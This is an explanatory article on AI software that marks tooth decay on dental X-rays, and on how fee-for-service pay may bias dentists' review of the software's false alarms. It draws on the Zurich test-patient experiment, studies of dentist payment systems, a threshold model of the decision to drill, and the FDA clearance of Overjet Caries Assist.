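# Oversight of diagnostic AI when clinicians profit from more detected disease: the case of dental X-rays

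## From an X-ray to a bill: how dental AI is used and who reviews it

AI software for dental X-rays marks signs of possible disease, chiefly tooth decay (caries) and loss of the bone around the roots. Vendors sell it to dental practices as an aid to the dentist, and US regulators have cleared such products on the condition that a dentist reviews the findings. Many of these dentists work under fee-for-service, which pays them or their practice for each procedure, while others receive a salary or a fixed sum per patient. A dentist paid by the procedure is supposed to catch the software's false alarms but earns money when one leads to a filling. Patients are badly placed to notice an unnecessary filling, because most can't interpret an X-ray and a filled tooth looks the same whether or not it needed the filling.

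A minority of dentists use the software so far. The ADA Health Policy Institute's *Dentists Use AI to Make Appointments More Efficient, but Draw the Line* (2026) found that 22.8% of responding US dentists used AI for imaging and diagnostics in mid-2026, and another 25.4% planned to. The institute belongs to the American Dental Association (ADA), the largest US association of dentists. Its sample was 552 dentists in private practice, according to Dental Tribune's *Dentists turn to AI but hold back on treatment recommendations*, and the institute notes that other researchers have found higher use. In Britain, the Dental Defence Union, which supports dental professionals in legal and disciplinary trouble, surveyed 242 of them. *More than half of dental professionals using AI despite concerns* (2026), published by the trade site GDPUK, reports that 11.3% used decision-support tools such as AI-assisted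 radiography and 46% used no AI in clinical practice. Of those who answered a question about workplace rules, 58.2% had no restrictions or guidance on AI.

Fewer than 5% of the US dentists used AI for treatment recommendations, and 82.6% had no plans to. The institute interprets this to mean that dentists will give some tasks to AI but keep clinical decisions for themselves. However, AI can still influence those decisions, because a mark it makes on an X-ray can lead to a filling even if no software recommended one. The following example shows how this can happen when an adult with no pain goes for a routine check-up.

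### The X-ray and the marks

The dentist decides whether to take X-rays. The ADA's *New Recommendations Confirm Dental X-Rays Most Effectively Used in Moderation* (2026) advises ordering them only after looking at the patient's history, earlier images and the current state of the mouth. To check for decay between the back teeth, dentists usually take a bitewing, which shows the crowns of the upper and lower back teeth together. A periapical X-ray shows whole teeth, including their roots. Under fee-for-service, the practice typically bills for the examination and the images, regardless of what the images show.

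The software then analyzes the images and overlays marks on them. One German product, dentalXrai Pro, marks surfaces where its algorithm predicts decay. In the experiment *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, 18 dentists, radiologists and final-year students saw these marks and then judged for themselves how far each lesion (an area of decay) had advanced. The practice commonly pays the vendor by subscription, so at this step the vendor earns money whether or not anyone needs treatment.

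Researchers measure the accuracy of the marks with a few ratios. Sensitivity is the share of diseased surfaces that the program marks, and specificity is the share of sound surfaces that it leaves unmarked. The positive predictive value is the share of marked surfaces that are diseased. *Artificial Intelligence Integrated with Intraoral Digital Imaging in Dental Caries Detection* (Kayali, Golkari and Mathur, 2026), a review of ten studies, gives 88% sensitivity and 91% specificity as representative results. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 tooth surfaces, 100 of them decayed, those rates would produce the following counts.

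| | Marked | Left unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decayed surfaces | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Sound surfaces | 81 | 819 | 900 |
| Total | 169 | 831 | 1,000 |

The program classifies about nine surfaces in ten correctly, yet only 88 of its 169 marks are on decayed surfaces, a positive predictive value of 52%. The rest are false positives, marks on surfaces with no disease. Sound surfaces far outnumber decayed ones, so a small error rate among them produces many false marks. In a healthier group of patients, with 25 decayed surfaces per 1,000, the same program would make about 110 marks per 1,000 surfaces, and only 22 would be correct. The 25 bitewings in the dentalXrai experiment showed 369 surfaces between teeth, about 15 each. On a bitewing with 15 such surfaces and no decay, a program with 91% specificity would place slightly more than one false mark on average.

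A vendor can reduce the false marks by changing the program's operating point, the balance between missed disease and false alarms. The program scores each suspect area and marks those above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the program in the example might mark 70 of the decayed surfaces and only 27 of the sound ones. That would raise the positive predictive value to 72% but leave 30 decayed surfaces unmarked. The right setting depends on how much harm a missed lesion does compared with a needless mark, which depends in turn on what the dentist does with the marks.

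All these ratios also depend on the reference standard, the judgement researchers take as the truth. In studies of dental AI, it is usually a consensus of experts looking at the same X-ray, so the experts and the program can make the same mistake. Kayali and colleagues put most trust in studies that examined tissue from the teeth themselves under a microscope (histology). They excluded 40 studies for lacking a proper reference standard. They also observe that researchers have mostly counted the additional lesions AI finds and given little attention to whether it leads to over-detection and unnecessary treatment.

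### The dentist's review

"Human oversight" here means that the dentist reviews the marks and may accept or reject each one, or add a lesion that the software missed. *Top 10 frequently asked questions on AI in dentistry* (Rattan, 2026) gives guidance on this to members of Dental Protection, another organisation that supports dentists in legal disputes. When a mark conflicts with the clinical findings, dentists should check the image quality, return to the patient's history and examination, and weigh everything together. They should then record why they accepted or overrode the software. The dentist remains legally responsible and cannot pass the duty of care to an algorithm.

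Rattan also asks dentists to report significant discrepancies to the vendor so that developers can improve the product. This would help with errors that dentists notice, but a dentist who accepts a false mark has no discrepancy to report. If a filling follows, the dentist may find sound tissue while drilling, but nobody else can inspect the tissue that has been removed.

Dentists ordinarily earn no separate fee for reviewing the AI's marks. A dentist who takes the time to remove three false marks gets the same examination fee as one who glances at the screen. Any further income comes from treating the findings that remain after the review.

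Even with no money at stake, a reviewer may accept an AI's errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental measurement of this bias in medicine. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

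The experimenters invented the AI and planted its errors, so the size of the drop in ordinary practice is uncertain. A dentist can also dry the tooth and look at it, which a radiologist at a screen cannot do. This check helps least between the back teeth, where the neighbouring tooth blocks the view and bitewings are most useful. Some dentists in the ADA survey also worried about their colleagues' reliance on AI. One feared that some would "rely on AI more than utilizing their own diagnostic skills." Another, who had tried AI on X-rays, was sceptical of it and put its accuracy at about 30%, though that figure was an impression rather than a measurement.

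### Why finding decay does not settle whether to drill

If the dentist agrees that the marked decay is real, the next decision is what to do about it. Caries starts when acid from bacteria draws mineral out of the enamel, the hard outer layer of the tooth. An enamel lesion is confined to that layer, while a dentin lesion has reached the softer layer beneath. At an early stage, the process can be stopped or reversed. *Minimalinvasive Kariesbehandlung (MIICM)* (2026), a policy statement from FDI, the world dental federation, lists ways to do this, including less sugar, brushing twice a day with fluoride toothpaste, cleaning between the teeth, and fluoride varnish or gel from the dentist. Invasive treatment, such as a filling or a crown, removes tooth substance that does not grow back.

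US dentists have detailed guidance on early lesions in the ADA's *Evidence-Based Clinical Practice Guideline on Nonrestorative Treatments for Carious Lesions* (2018). For decay between two permanent teeth that has not yet made a hole in the surface, the ADA's expert panel suggests one of these:

- fluoride varnish every three to six months
- resin infiltration, in which a liquid resin soaks into the porous enamel and hardens
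- resin infiltration together with varnish
- a sealant over the surface

The dentist should then check the lesion periodically. None of the options involves a filling. Even for an advanced cavity in the crown of a tooth, the panel describes how to halt the decay without a filling by applying silver diamine fluoride, a liquid that turns the treated area black. Most of these recommendations are conditional, which in the panel's grading means that most patients would want the suggested treatment but many would not. The ADA says on its page for the *Nonrestorative Treatments for Carious Lesions Clinical Practice Guideline* (2018) that the guideline does not establish a standard of care, so a dentist who fills an early lesion departs from the advice but does not break a rule.

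The panel's recommendations depend on whether the tooth's surface has a hole, which dentists have to infer from the depth of mineral loss shown on a bitewing. If the loss stays within the enamel, the surface is very probably intact. If it reaches only the outer third of the dentin, a hole is unlikely but possible. If it reaches the middle of the dentin, dentists generally assume there is a hole.

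Dentists differ widely over that middle zone. In the Dutch study *The relationship between self-reported preventive and curative orientations of dentists*, 57% of participating dentists would drill and fill a lesion between permanent teeth once it reached the outer third of the dentin, or sooner, in a hypothetical patient at low risk of further decay, and 97% would do so in a high-risk patient. Experts also disagree. In *Clinical practice guideline adaptation for risk-based caries management*, an Iranian panel accepted, without full agreement, leaving such lesions unfilled in low-risk patients. It rejected this for medium-risk patients, although one of the international guidelines it was adapting allowed it. The panel's main concern was that many patients in Iran do not return for routine follow-up, and an unmonitored lesion may reach the nerve.

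The ADA's newer guideline on fillings, *Evidence-based clinical practice guideline on restorative treatments for caries lesions* (Dhar, Pilcher and colleagues, 2023), covers how much decayed tissue to remove and which material to use once a dentist has decided to fill. It explicitly leaves open when a lesion needs a filling. So the software can correctly detect a lesion at exactly the depth where professional advice leaves the dentist the most discretion, and a dentist who fills the tooth can defend the choice.

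### Three ways for a finding to go wrong

"Error" can mean several different things when, for example, the software marks the side of a molar where it touches the next tooth.

In one version of this case, the surface is sound and the dark patch appears only because the two teeth overlap in the image, so the mark is a false positive. A careful look at the image, or a second X-ray from a better angle, might show the error.

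The molar might instead have a real enamel lesion that stopped growing years ago. Marking it would be overdiagnosis if the lesion would never have harmed the patient, even though the detection is correct. No expert could call the mark wrong from this image alone. The dentist would need older X-rays, or would have to wait some months, to learn that the lesion is not growing.

Overtreatment is treatment the patient did not need. Drilling and filling the molar would be overtreatment in either of these cases. It would also be overtreatment if the lesion is active and would have got worse, but fluoride and a check in six months would have dealt with it. Noninvasive treatment can also be overtreatment. In the Dutch study, more than 40% of the young patients had no curative treatment, while 60% received fluoride applications, and the researchers thought it plausible that some of those applications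 were overtreatment.

In measures of accuracy, the false positive counts as an error, but the old, harmless lesion and the active one that needed only fluoride are both among the 88 correct marks in the table. A program could therefore improve on all of these measures while the dentists who use it place more unnecessary fillings. The 12 lesions that the program left unmarked can also lead to harm. Any of them may grow until the tooth needs a large filling or a root canal, and a dentist who would have found it without the program may overlook it because the screen shows no mark there.

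### The proposal, the patient's consent and the bill

The dentist turns the accepted findings into a treatment plan and explains it to the patient. In the ADA survey, 13.2% of dentists used AI to explain clinical findings to patients. Rattan argues that consent is not valid unless patients understand how the technology influences their care, and so advises dentists to tell them about the risk of false positives and false negatives. The patient then agrees, declines or asks another dentist. The decision is formally the patient's, but most of the information behind it comes from the dentist who would do the work, and who can now show the patient a coloured outline on a screen to support it.

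If the patient agrees, the dentist treats the tooth and the practice bills the patient, an insurer or a government programme. US dental spending from these sources totalled $189 billion in 2024, according to the ADA Health Policy Institute's *National Dental Expenditures, 2024*. An insurer may refuse to pay for a filling, so it is one of the few parties with a reason to doubt the finding. A practice owner keeps what remains of the fee after costs, while an employed dentist may get a share of the billings or a flat salary. Some practices belong to companies that run many of them. If the dentist chooses to wait instead of treating the tooth, the practice receives only the examination fee and perhaps a fee for varnish.

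Profiting from treatment does not make a dentist dishonest. Training, reputation and the threat of legal action discourage overtreatment, and dentists paid a fixed sum per patient instead have an incentive to leave decay untreated. Still, when a test patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, some proposed it anyway, with no AI involved.

Oversight of dental AI depends on whether dentists remove the software's false and unhelpful findings even though each finding they keep can bring in a fee. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to software, and the profit motive would both let false marks through, but they would have different effects on the tooth surfaces that the software leaves unmarked. A dentist who defers to the software will leave those surfaces alone, so setting it to mark fewer surfaces should reduce drilling. A dentist looking for extra work will accept the marks and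 look for more, so the same setting will reduce treatment much less. A dentist who reviews as regulators intend will remove false marks as readily as add missed lesions, and will sometimes decide to monitor a real lesion instead of treating it.

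## How 180 dentists advised a patient who needed no treatment

To find out whether dentists recommend needless treatment, researchers need a patient whose correct treatment they already know. *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017; final version in *The Economic Journal*, 2020) describes such a test in the Swiss canton of Zurich. In 2016, the researchers sent one man to 180 dentists for a check-up, with a single X-ray and a rehearsed story. None of the dentists knew about the experiment.

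Most Zurich dentists are self-employed and keep the profit from the treatment they provide. Swiss patients pay 85–90% of dental costs themselves, so there is usually no insurer to question a filling. The Swiss Dental Association publishes binding treatment guidelines for common cases, which gave the researchers a firmer standard than the American guidance on early lesions would have.

### The test patient

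The researchers needed someone with a small, stable dental flaw who was willing to attend 180 appointments. They sent more than 6,000 emails, placed an advertisement, and got 49 replies. After interviews, a dental examination and an assessment of reliability, they chose a man in his twenties who had a shallow enamel lesion between two teeth.

Four reference dentists independently examined the patient and his X-ray. All four concluded that the decay had not reached the dentin and that, under the guidelines, it should not be filled. They advised him to keep brushing well and have it checked in a year. They considered the diagnosis almost effortless, with hardly any room for error. He also had two even smaller lesions and a shadow under an old filling, caused by a bonding material that does not show up on X-rays. The four dentists agreed that none of these needed treatment either.

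At each visit the patient handed over the same digital X-ray and said that a dental hygiene practice had taken it and advised him to see a dentist. In Zurich such practices operate separately from dentists, so the story was plausible. If the dentist proposed treatment, the patient asked for a cost estimate. The reference dentists confirmed his condition after 30, 60, 120 and 180 visits, and a new X-ray taken after the study showed that the lesion had not advanced.

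### What the dentists recommended

Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28%, recommended at least one filling, which the researchers counted as overtreatment. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs (about $550). They proposed between one and six fillings each, and together they named 13 different teeth.

Between them, the dentists proposed filling more different teeth than a preference for treating early lesions can explain. A dentist with that preference would have chosen a tooth at one of the four gaps between teeth where the X-ray showed anything at all. Those gaps involve at most eight teeth, even if dentists disagreed about which neighbour to fill at each one. Some dentists must therefore have seen decay where the reference dentists saw none, or proposed a filling without believing it was needed.

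The patient could not have told which dentists were recommending needless treatment, because dental care is largely a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge whether it was necessary even after receiving it. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter contrast such goods with clothes, which buyers can inspect in the shop, and wine, which they can judge by drinking it. A patient who never learns that a filling was needless has no reason to complain or change dentists, so competition does little to discourage bad advice. Car repairs and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city have the same problem, and field experiments have found overtreatment in both.

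### Empty appointment books, clothes and second opinions

The researchers also recorded how soon each dentist could offer an appointment. The average wait was 6.2 working days at practices that recommended fillings and 9.8 at the others. After adjustment for other factors, each extra day of waiting lowered the probability of a needless recommendation by about one percentage point. Gottschalk and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity. A dentist with free appointments gains from any profitable treatment, whereas a fully booked dentist would have to displace other work. This would also explain why a practice's prices made no detectable difference, since even a cheap filling earns more than an unfilled appointment. The number of dentists nearby had no significant effect either.

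Another possible explanation for the waiting times is that patients avoid poor dentists, who would then have both short waits and more mistaken diagnoses. The researchers wanted to check this against online ratings, but 61% of the dentists had no rating even on Google, which covered more of them than any other site.

The researchers varied how wealthy the patient appeared and whether he said he was seeking another opinion. At half the visits he wore a good suit and an expensive watch and said he was a translator at a bank. At the other half he wore cheap clothes and said he was a translation student doing an internship. Separately, at half the visits he mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free opinions and was waiting for a reply.

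| Patient's appearance | No mention of another opinion | Awaiting an online opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap clothes | 17 of 45 (38%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| Suit and watch | 9 of 45 (20%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |

*Visits at which the dentist recommended at least one filling.*

When the patient did not mention the website, dentists were about 17 percentage points less likely to recommend unnecessary treatment if he wore the suit, a statistically significant difference. This surprised the researchers, since a richer patient can more easily pay. Dentists may sympathise more with people of their own status, or may want to keep a patient who will spend more over the years. One of the reference dentists suggested that colleagues might fill a poorer patient's tooth as a precaution because they doubt he will return. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, although the last fits less well with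 a patient who arrives with a recent X-ray and so plainly takes some interest in his teeth.

The pending second opinion had no significant effect. Dentists may have assumed they could defend a filling whatever a stranger wrote online. They even tended to bill more for the examination when the patient mentioned the website. The reference dentists found unnecessary diagnostic items on 18 of 90 bills when he had mentioned it and 9 of 90 when he had not, but the difference was only weakly significant. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, in *Reveal it or conceal it*, similarly found that telling a computer repairer about another expert's opinion did not raise the success rate.

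Getting a second opinion is different from mentioning one. In *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016) found that being able to buy a second opinion significantly reduced overtreatment in a laboratory market. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that a Zurich patient who has been told to have a filling would save money on average by paying for a second examination if their initial chance of needing one was below 47%.

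Swiss practices must display their price level, but only 39% did. Dentists at those practices were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend a needless filling, perhaps because dentists who follow one rule tend to follow others. Practice owners were about 16 points more likely than employed dentists, who often have a fixed income, to recommend one. This fits a profit motive, but the result is only weakly significant, and just 16% of the dentists were not owners. The country where a dentist had trained made no significant difference.

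Honest mistakes may explain part of the 28%, but they can't easily explain all of it, because the same mouth and the same X-ray got different advice when the patient changed his clothes. The experiment had no comparison group of dentists with nothing to gain from a filling, so the 28% doesn't measure the effect of fees. It also comes from one patient's first visits to dentists in one canton.

### The same dentists on fees and on salary

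Better evidence on fees comes from dentists who changed from one form of pay to another. Chalkley and Listl (2018), in *First do no harm*, analyzed about 1.3 million treatment claims from Scotland's National Health Service (NHS) between January 1998 and September 2007, covering 200,326 patients and 3,144 dentists. Some dentists earned a salary, while the rest received a fixed sum for each registered patient plus a fee for each procedure, including each X-ray.

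Dentists who choose a salary may differ from those who choose fees, and so may their patients. Chalkley and Listl therefore used a statistical model that compares each dentist and each patient with themselves over time. Constant differences, such as a dentist's general caution or a patient's bad teeth, don't affect this comparison. The estimated effect of fees thus comes from dentists who switched. The data contain 291 switches from fees to salary and 216 from salary to fees.

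Dentists took X-rays in 19.3% of all courses of treatment. When dentists moved from salary to fees, the probability of an X-ray rose by 6.0 percentage points for patients who shared the cost and by 6.8 points for patients exempt from charges. Exemption itself added 2.6 points with a salaried dentist and 3.4 with a fee-paid one. An exempt patient with a fee-paid dentist was therefore 9.4 points more likely to have an X-ray than one who shared the cost and had a salaried dentist. Chalkley and Listl suggest that a dentist needs less effort to persuade a patient who pays nothing.

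The results barely changed when the researchers left out root canal treatment and similar work, which normally requires X-rays. They also checked whether a dentist's future form of pay predicted current X-rays, which it should not if pay is the cause, and found no effect. Among patients with at least ten courses of treatment, however, the combined effect fell to 4.1 points, and for those who shared the cost, the effect of fees nearly vanished. Fee-paid dentists took especially many X-rays of new patients. The Zurich patient was new to every dentist he saw, so his experience may overstate what regular patients face.

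Only about 13% of the dentists switched, and they may have been unusually sensitive to money. Some may have switched because they already wanted to practise differently. We also can't tell from the claims which X-rays were justified, and salaried dentists may have taken too few. In the University of York's *Patient exposure to X-rays depends on how dentists are paid* (2018), Listl says, "We can't say whether our study observed excessive X-raying".

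### Whether fixed pay leaves disease untreated

Dental practices have the strongest incentive to undertreat under capitation, which pays them a fixed sum per registered patient, because they bear the cost of every filling and get nothing extra for it.

In Northern Ireland, 11 NHS practices moved from fees to capitation in August 2015 and back a year later. *The impact of changing provider remuneration on clinical activity and quality* (Hill, Howarth and colleagues, 2020) compared them with 18 similar practices that stayed on fees. Relative to those, the pilot practices provided about 175 fewer items of treatment a month per 1,000 registered patients under capitation. When fees returned, the number rose by 174. Patients' teeth can't have improved and then worsened in step with the payment changes, so the payment method must explain much of the difference in treatment. Some practices may have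 exaggerated the fall by treating patients early, before capitation began.

Dentists placed fewer fissure sealants, which protect the grooves of back teeth from decay, as well as fewer doubtful fillings. Patients reported fewer X-rays, more visits to hygienists and longer waits for check-ups, but their answers to the other 27 questions showed no effect. Only about 27% of those surveyed replied, and patients are poor judges of missing treatment for the same reason they are poor judges of needless treatment. Hill and colleagues warn against assuming that less treatment was worse, since fillings have a limited life and fewer of them might leave patients better off.

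An earlier study is more worrying. *Does capitation affect the delivery of oral healthcare and access to services?* (Hill, Birch and colleagues, 2017) compared 13 new capitation practices in areas of Northern Ireland that had lacked NHS dentists with 57 nearby practices paid by fee for service. Per 100 patients seen, the capitation practices provided about 17 fewer fillings and 10 fewer examinations but 6 more extractions. This could be because dentists left decay until they could no longer save the tooth, or because patients arrived with worse teeth after years without a dentist. The researchers describe their results only as associations.

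Randomized evidence is scarce. A systematic review by Brocklehurst, Price and colleagues (2013), *The effect of different methods of remuneration on the behaviour*, found only one suitable trial comparing capitation with fees, a three-year British trial in children. Dentists on capitation did fewer fillings and filled teeth at a later stage of decay. They also gave more preventive advice and, unlike the dentists in the new Northern Irish practices, extracted fewer teeth. According to *Paying for prevention in clinical practice*, children in the capitation areas had more decayed teeth, but the difference was significant in only one of four pairs of areas, and the later fillings did not appear to compromise dental health. Brocklehurst and colleagues rated the evidence as low or very low in quality.

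Swedish patients can choose between prepaid dental care and paying fees for treatment. *Relationship between risk assessment and payment models in Swedish Public Dental Service* reports that the prepaid group averaged 0.8 newly decayed or filled tooth surfaces over three years, and the fee group 1.6. But patients at lower risk tended to choose prepayment. The measure also counts fillings, so unnecessary fillings would make the fee group look less healthy.

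Together, these studies give good reason to think that dentists provide more treatment when they earn a fee for each procedure than when they don't. They do not establish which amount of treatment is closer to what patients need, so changing how dentists are paid could replace needless fillings with untreated decay.

### A rule for when to drill

Chalkley and Listl explain their results with a model in which a dentist takes an X-ray once the patient's condition passes a threshold, and a higher payment lowers the threshold. A simpler version works for fillings. Let *p* be the probability, in the dentist's judgement, that a tooth has disease that needs a filling. *B* is the benefit of filling it if so, *H* is the harm of filling it if not, and *f* is the weight that the dentist gives to the fee, all measured on the same scale. The dentist fills the tooth when

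*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* + *f* > 0,

which is the same as

*p* > (*H* − *f*) / (*B* + *H*).

Suppose *B* is 100 and *H* is 60. These numbers are invented, so the thresholds below are only illustrative. A dentist who gives the fee no weight fills the tooth when *p* is above 60/160, or 37.5%. If the dentist gives the fee a weight of 30, half the harm of a needless filling, the threshold falls to 30/160, or 18.75%. This dentist still cares about the patient and leaves a tooth alone if it is very probably sound. The fee changes the decision only for teeth whose *p* lies between the two thresholds.

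AI marks can easily fall into that range. In the earlier example of 1,000 tooth surfaces, the program made 169 marks, 88 of them on decayed surfaces. If half of those 88 surfaces needed a filling, the average mark would have a 26% chance of being on a surface that needed one. A dentist who learned nothing more about the marks would accept them all if there were a fee and reject them all otherwise.

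In practice, the dentist reviews each mark and is more confident about some than others. The next table shows a hypothetical example in which the dentist sorts 100 marks into three groups and the dentist's estimates are accurate.

| Estimated chance that a filling is needed | Marks | Filling needed | Filling not needed | Decision with no weight on the fee | Decision with a weight of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
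| 60% | 40 | 24 | 16 | Fill | Fill |
| 25% | 40 | 10 | 30 | Leave | Fill |
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 18 | Leave | Leave |

The fee doubles the number of fillings from 40 to 80. Of the extra 40, 10 treat disease that the other dentist would have left, and 30 are needless. On the scale used here, patients gain 1,000 from the 10 useful fillings and lose 1,800 from the 30 needless ones, a net loss of 800. The dentist does the extra fillings anyway because the fees add 1,200, which is more than that loss.

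The fee also affects how carefully a dentist checks. Suppose a mark has a 40% chance of needing a filling, and either dentist would fill it if they had to decide at once. A second X-ray from a better angle might settle the question. If it is perfectly reliable, the value of preventing a needless filling this way is (1 − *p*)(*H* − *f*). This is 36 without the fee and 18 with it, because a dentist who finds that the tooth is sound loses the income. If the second X-ray takes time and trouble worth 20, only the dentist who ignores the fee will take it.

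On a surface that the software left unmarked, the fee instead increases the incentive to check. Suppose a faint shadow there has a 10% chance of being disease that needs a filling, so that either dentist would leave it alone without a closer look. A perfect check may find disease to treat, so it is worth *p*(*B* + *f*), which is 10 without the fee and 13 with it.

The rule therefore predicts that fee-paid dentists will be good at catching disease the software missed but poor at removing its false alarms. Catching missed disease helps patients, but a regulator who relies on dentists to correct both kinds of error would get much less protection against false alarms.

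### What would break the rule

A full appointment book should remove much of the effect. The weight *f* is the dentist's gain over the next best use of the time, so it shrinks when other paying patients are waiting. The Zurich waiting times fit this. If they reflect spare capacity, the same software could lead to more needless fillings in a half-empty practice than in a busy one.

Professional ethics could lower *f* as well, or raise the weight that a dentist gives to *H*. In Zurich, 130 dentists could have sold a filling but did not recommend one. If the case was as clear as the reference dentists thought, *p* was close to zero, and a dentist who weighed the fee at 30 and the harm at 60 would have left the tooth alone. So the 50 who recommended fillings either misjudged the tooth or gave the fee more weight than the harm. Giving the fee more weight does not require much greed, because a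 dentist who thinks a small filling is nearly harmless might set *H* at 20.

The rule also assumes that the fee does not change *p*. A dentist who wants a shadow to be decay may come to believe that it is, and would then recommend the filling in good faith, so appeals to honesty would not help much.

Concern for reputation restrains overtreatment only if someone finds out about it. Patients rarely discover that a filling was needless, but they notice when a tooth starts to hurt six months after a clean check-up. A dentist who worries about reputation may therefore fear missed disease more than needless treatment, and so have a lower threshold for treatment even when paid a salary.

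The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. If the dentist can check an early lesion again in a year, filling it today adds little benefit even when the disease is real. With *B* at 20 instead of 100, the threshold is 75% without the fee and 37.5% with it. The fee again halves the threshold, but the extra teeth filled now include ones that a dentist with no stake in the filling would watch for some time.

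Under capitation, *f* can be negative, because each filling uses the practice's time and materials. At −30 the threshold rises to about 56%, and the bias in the review reverses. The dentist would readily dismiss the software's false alarms, along with some marks on teeth that need a filling, and would have little reason to look for decay it had missed. This bias would be weaker in a practice that expects to keep its patients for years, since the practice would later have to treat the decay it had left.

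## The US clearance of Overjet's decay detector

On March 27, 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a new version of Overjet Caries Assist, a Boston company's program for outlining suspected decay on dental X-rays. For this type of clearance, called 510(k), a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but not that patients end up with healthier teeth. The FDA (2023) published its clearance letter with a summary, numbered K222746, in which Overjet describes the product and its tests.

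### Intended use and warnings

The program analyzes bitewing and periapical X-rays of patients aged 12 or older who have their permanent teeth. Its marks appear while the dentist reads the image, and the dentist can hide or edit them and draw new ones. Overjet describes the marks as additional information that does not replace the dentist's own full review or clinical judgement, and warns dentists not to treat the program as the "sole decision-making tool for diagnosis or treatment." The summary contains no procedure for the review, such as when to take a second X-ray or how to record a rejected mark.

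Overjet built one safeguard against false alarms into the software. Where neighbouring teeth overlap heavily in the image, the program marks a dark patch only if it is still distinct.

Overjet gave blunter warnings about an earlier version, which the FDA cleared in May 2022 (K212519). *Overjet Caries Assist*, a copy of the FDA file posted by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, includes Overjet's statement that false results "could result in unnecessary treatment on rare occasions." Overjet also warned that the program would miss some decay, which could delay necessary treatment. In the 2023 summary, the company still mentions false positives and false negatives but omits both consequences.

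### Where the 15% target came from

For the 2023 clearance, Overjet compared the new version with its 2022 version. The new version could also read periapical X-rays, accept images from more makes of sensor and be used for patients from age 12 instead of 18. Overjet listed the same performance target for both versions, an increase in dentists' sensitivity of more than 15%. It listed no limit on how far dentists' specificity could fall, although its tests included a combined score that penalizes false marks.

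The comparison device (or predicate) for the 2022 version was an older program, Carestream Dental's Logicon Caries Detector. In that file, Overjet compared its target of more than 15% with an increase of "approximately 20%" for Logicon. The target is thus similar to what an earlier product had achieved. Overjet gave no reason why 15% would be enough to benefit patients.

Logicon had a narrower purpose. It looked for decay that had reached the dentin on unfilled surfaces between teeth, and the dentist selected the region to analyze. Innolitics' *Second Opinion*, which reproduces the file for a competing product from Pearl, describes Logicon's test. Eighteen readers judged 175 tooth surfaces, and the reference standard was what a dentist saw when exposing the lesion before filling it. Sensitivity rose significantly, while specificity fell slightly but not significantly.

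Overjet's program marks decay of any depth, including enamel lesions, and was tested against the judgement of experts looking at the same X-rays. The chain of equivalence that led to it began with a program for deeper decay, which was tested against opened teeth.

The target is also ambiguous, because it could mean a rise in percentage points or a relative increase. In the 2023 tests, dentists' sensitivity on bitewings rose from 64.6% to 78.5%. This is a rise of 13.9 percentage points, which is below 15, but a relative increase of about 22%. Overjet reports that all its tests met their requirements, so it presumably meant a relative increase. The 2022 version met the target under either reading, with a rise from 57.9% to 76.2%.

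### The tests with and without dentists

Overjet first tested the software alone on 1,293 bitewings and 1,314 periapical images. Three US dentists labelled the decay, and an oral radiologist settled their disagreements. On bitewings, the software had a sensitivity of 76.6% and a specificity of 99.1%. This specificity is much higher than the representative 91% that Kayali and colleagues reported. On 900 sound surfaces, it would mean about 8 false marks instead of 81.

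The company then ran a reader study with 28 US dentists. Fourteen read 330 bitewings and the other 14 read 330 periapical images. In each set, 94 images showed decay. Each dentist read every image in their set twice, once with the software's marks and once without, with a four-week gap to make it harder to remember the first reading. The dentists outlined suspected decay and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Three dentists and a radiologist again set the reference standard.

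| Bitewing results | Dentists alone | Dentists with software | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all lesions | 64.6% | 78.5% | 76.6% |
| Sensitivity, enamel lesions | 61.8% | 77.6% | 74.4% |
| Sensitivity, dentin lesions | 68.5% | 79.9% | 79.5% |
| Sensitivity, decay at existing fillings | 51.2% | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| Specificity | 99.0% | 98.6% | 99.1% |

*The software-alone results come from a larger set of images, so small differences between the last two columns may not be meaningful.*

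On periapical images, dentists' sensitivity rose from 65.6% to 79.0% and specificity fell from 98.0% to 97.6%. The combined score, which rises when readers locate more lesions and falls when they confidently mark sound areas, improved significantly for both kinds of image. On bitewings, it rose from 0.729 to 0.785, where 1 is perfect.

The dentists improved more on enamel lesions (15.8 points) than on dentin lesions (11.4 points). This is an advantage when a dentist responds to early decay with fluoride and a later check, but a dentist who fills early lesions will drill more teeth.

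### What the percentages mean for one patient

The bitewings in the software-alone test showed 27,920 surfaces, or about 21.6 per image. At that rate, a set of four bitewings shows about 86. Suppose 4 of a patient's 86 surfaces are decayed. A dentist with the average results from the reader study would find the following.

| | Dentist alone | Dentist with software |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions found, patient with 4 decayed surfaces | 2.6 | 3.1 |
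| False positives, same patient | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| False positives, patient with no decay | 0.9 | 1.2 |

In 100 patients with four decayed surfaces each, the software would help the dentist find about 56 more lesions, but it would also lead to about 33 more false positives. If half of all the lesions were in enamel, roughly 32 of the extra ones would be in enamel and 23 in dentin. Only about a quarter of all the additional findings would then be real decay that had reached the dentin, where a filling is more often appropriate.

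In 100 patients with no decay, the software would add about 34 false positives and no benefit. If a quarter of a practice's patients each had four decayed surfaces and the rest had none, the software would find about 14 more lesions per 100 patients and add about 34 false positives.

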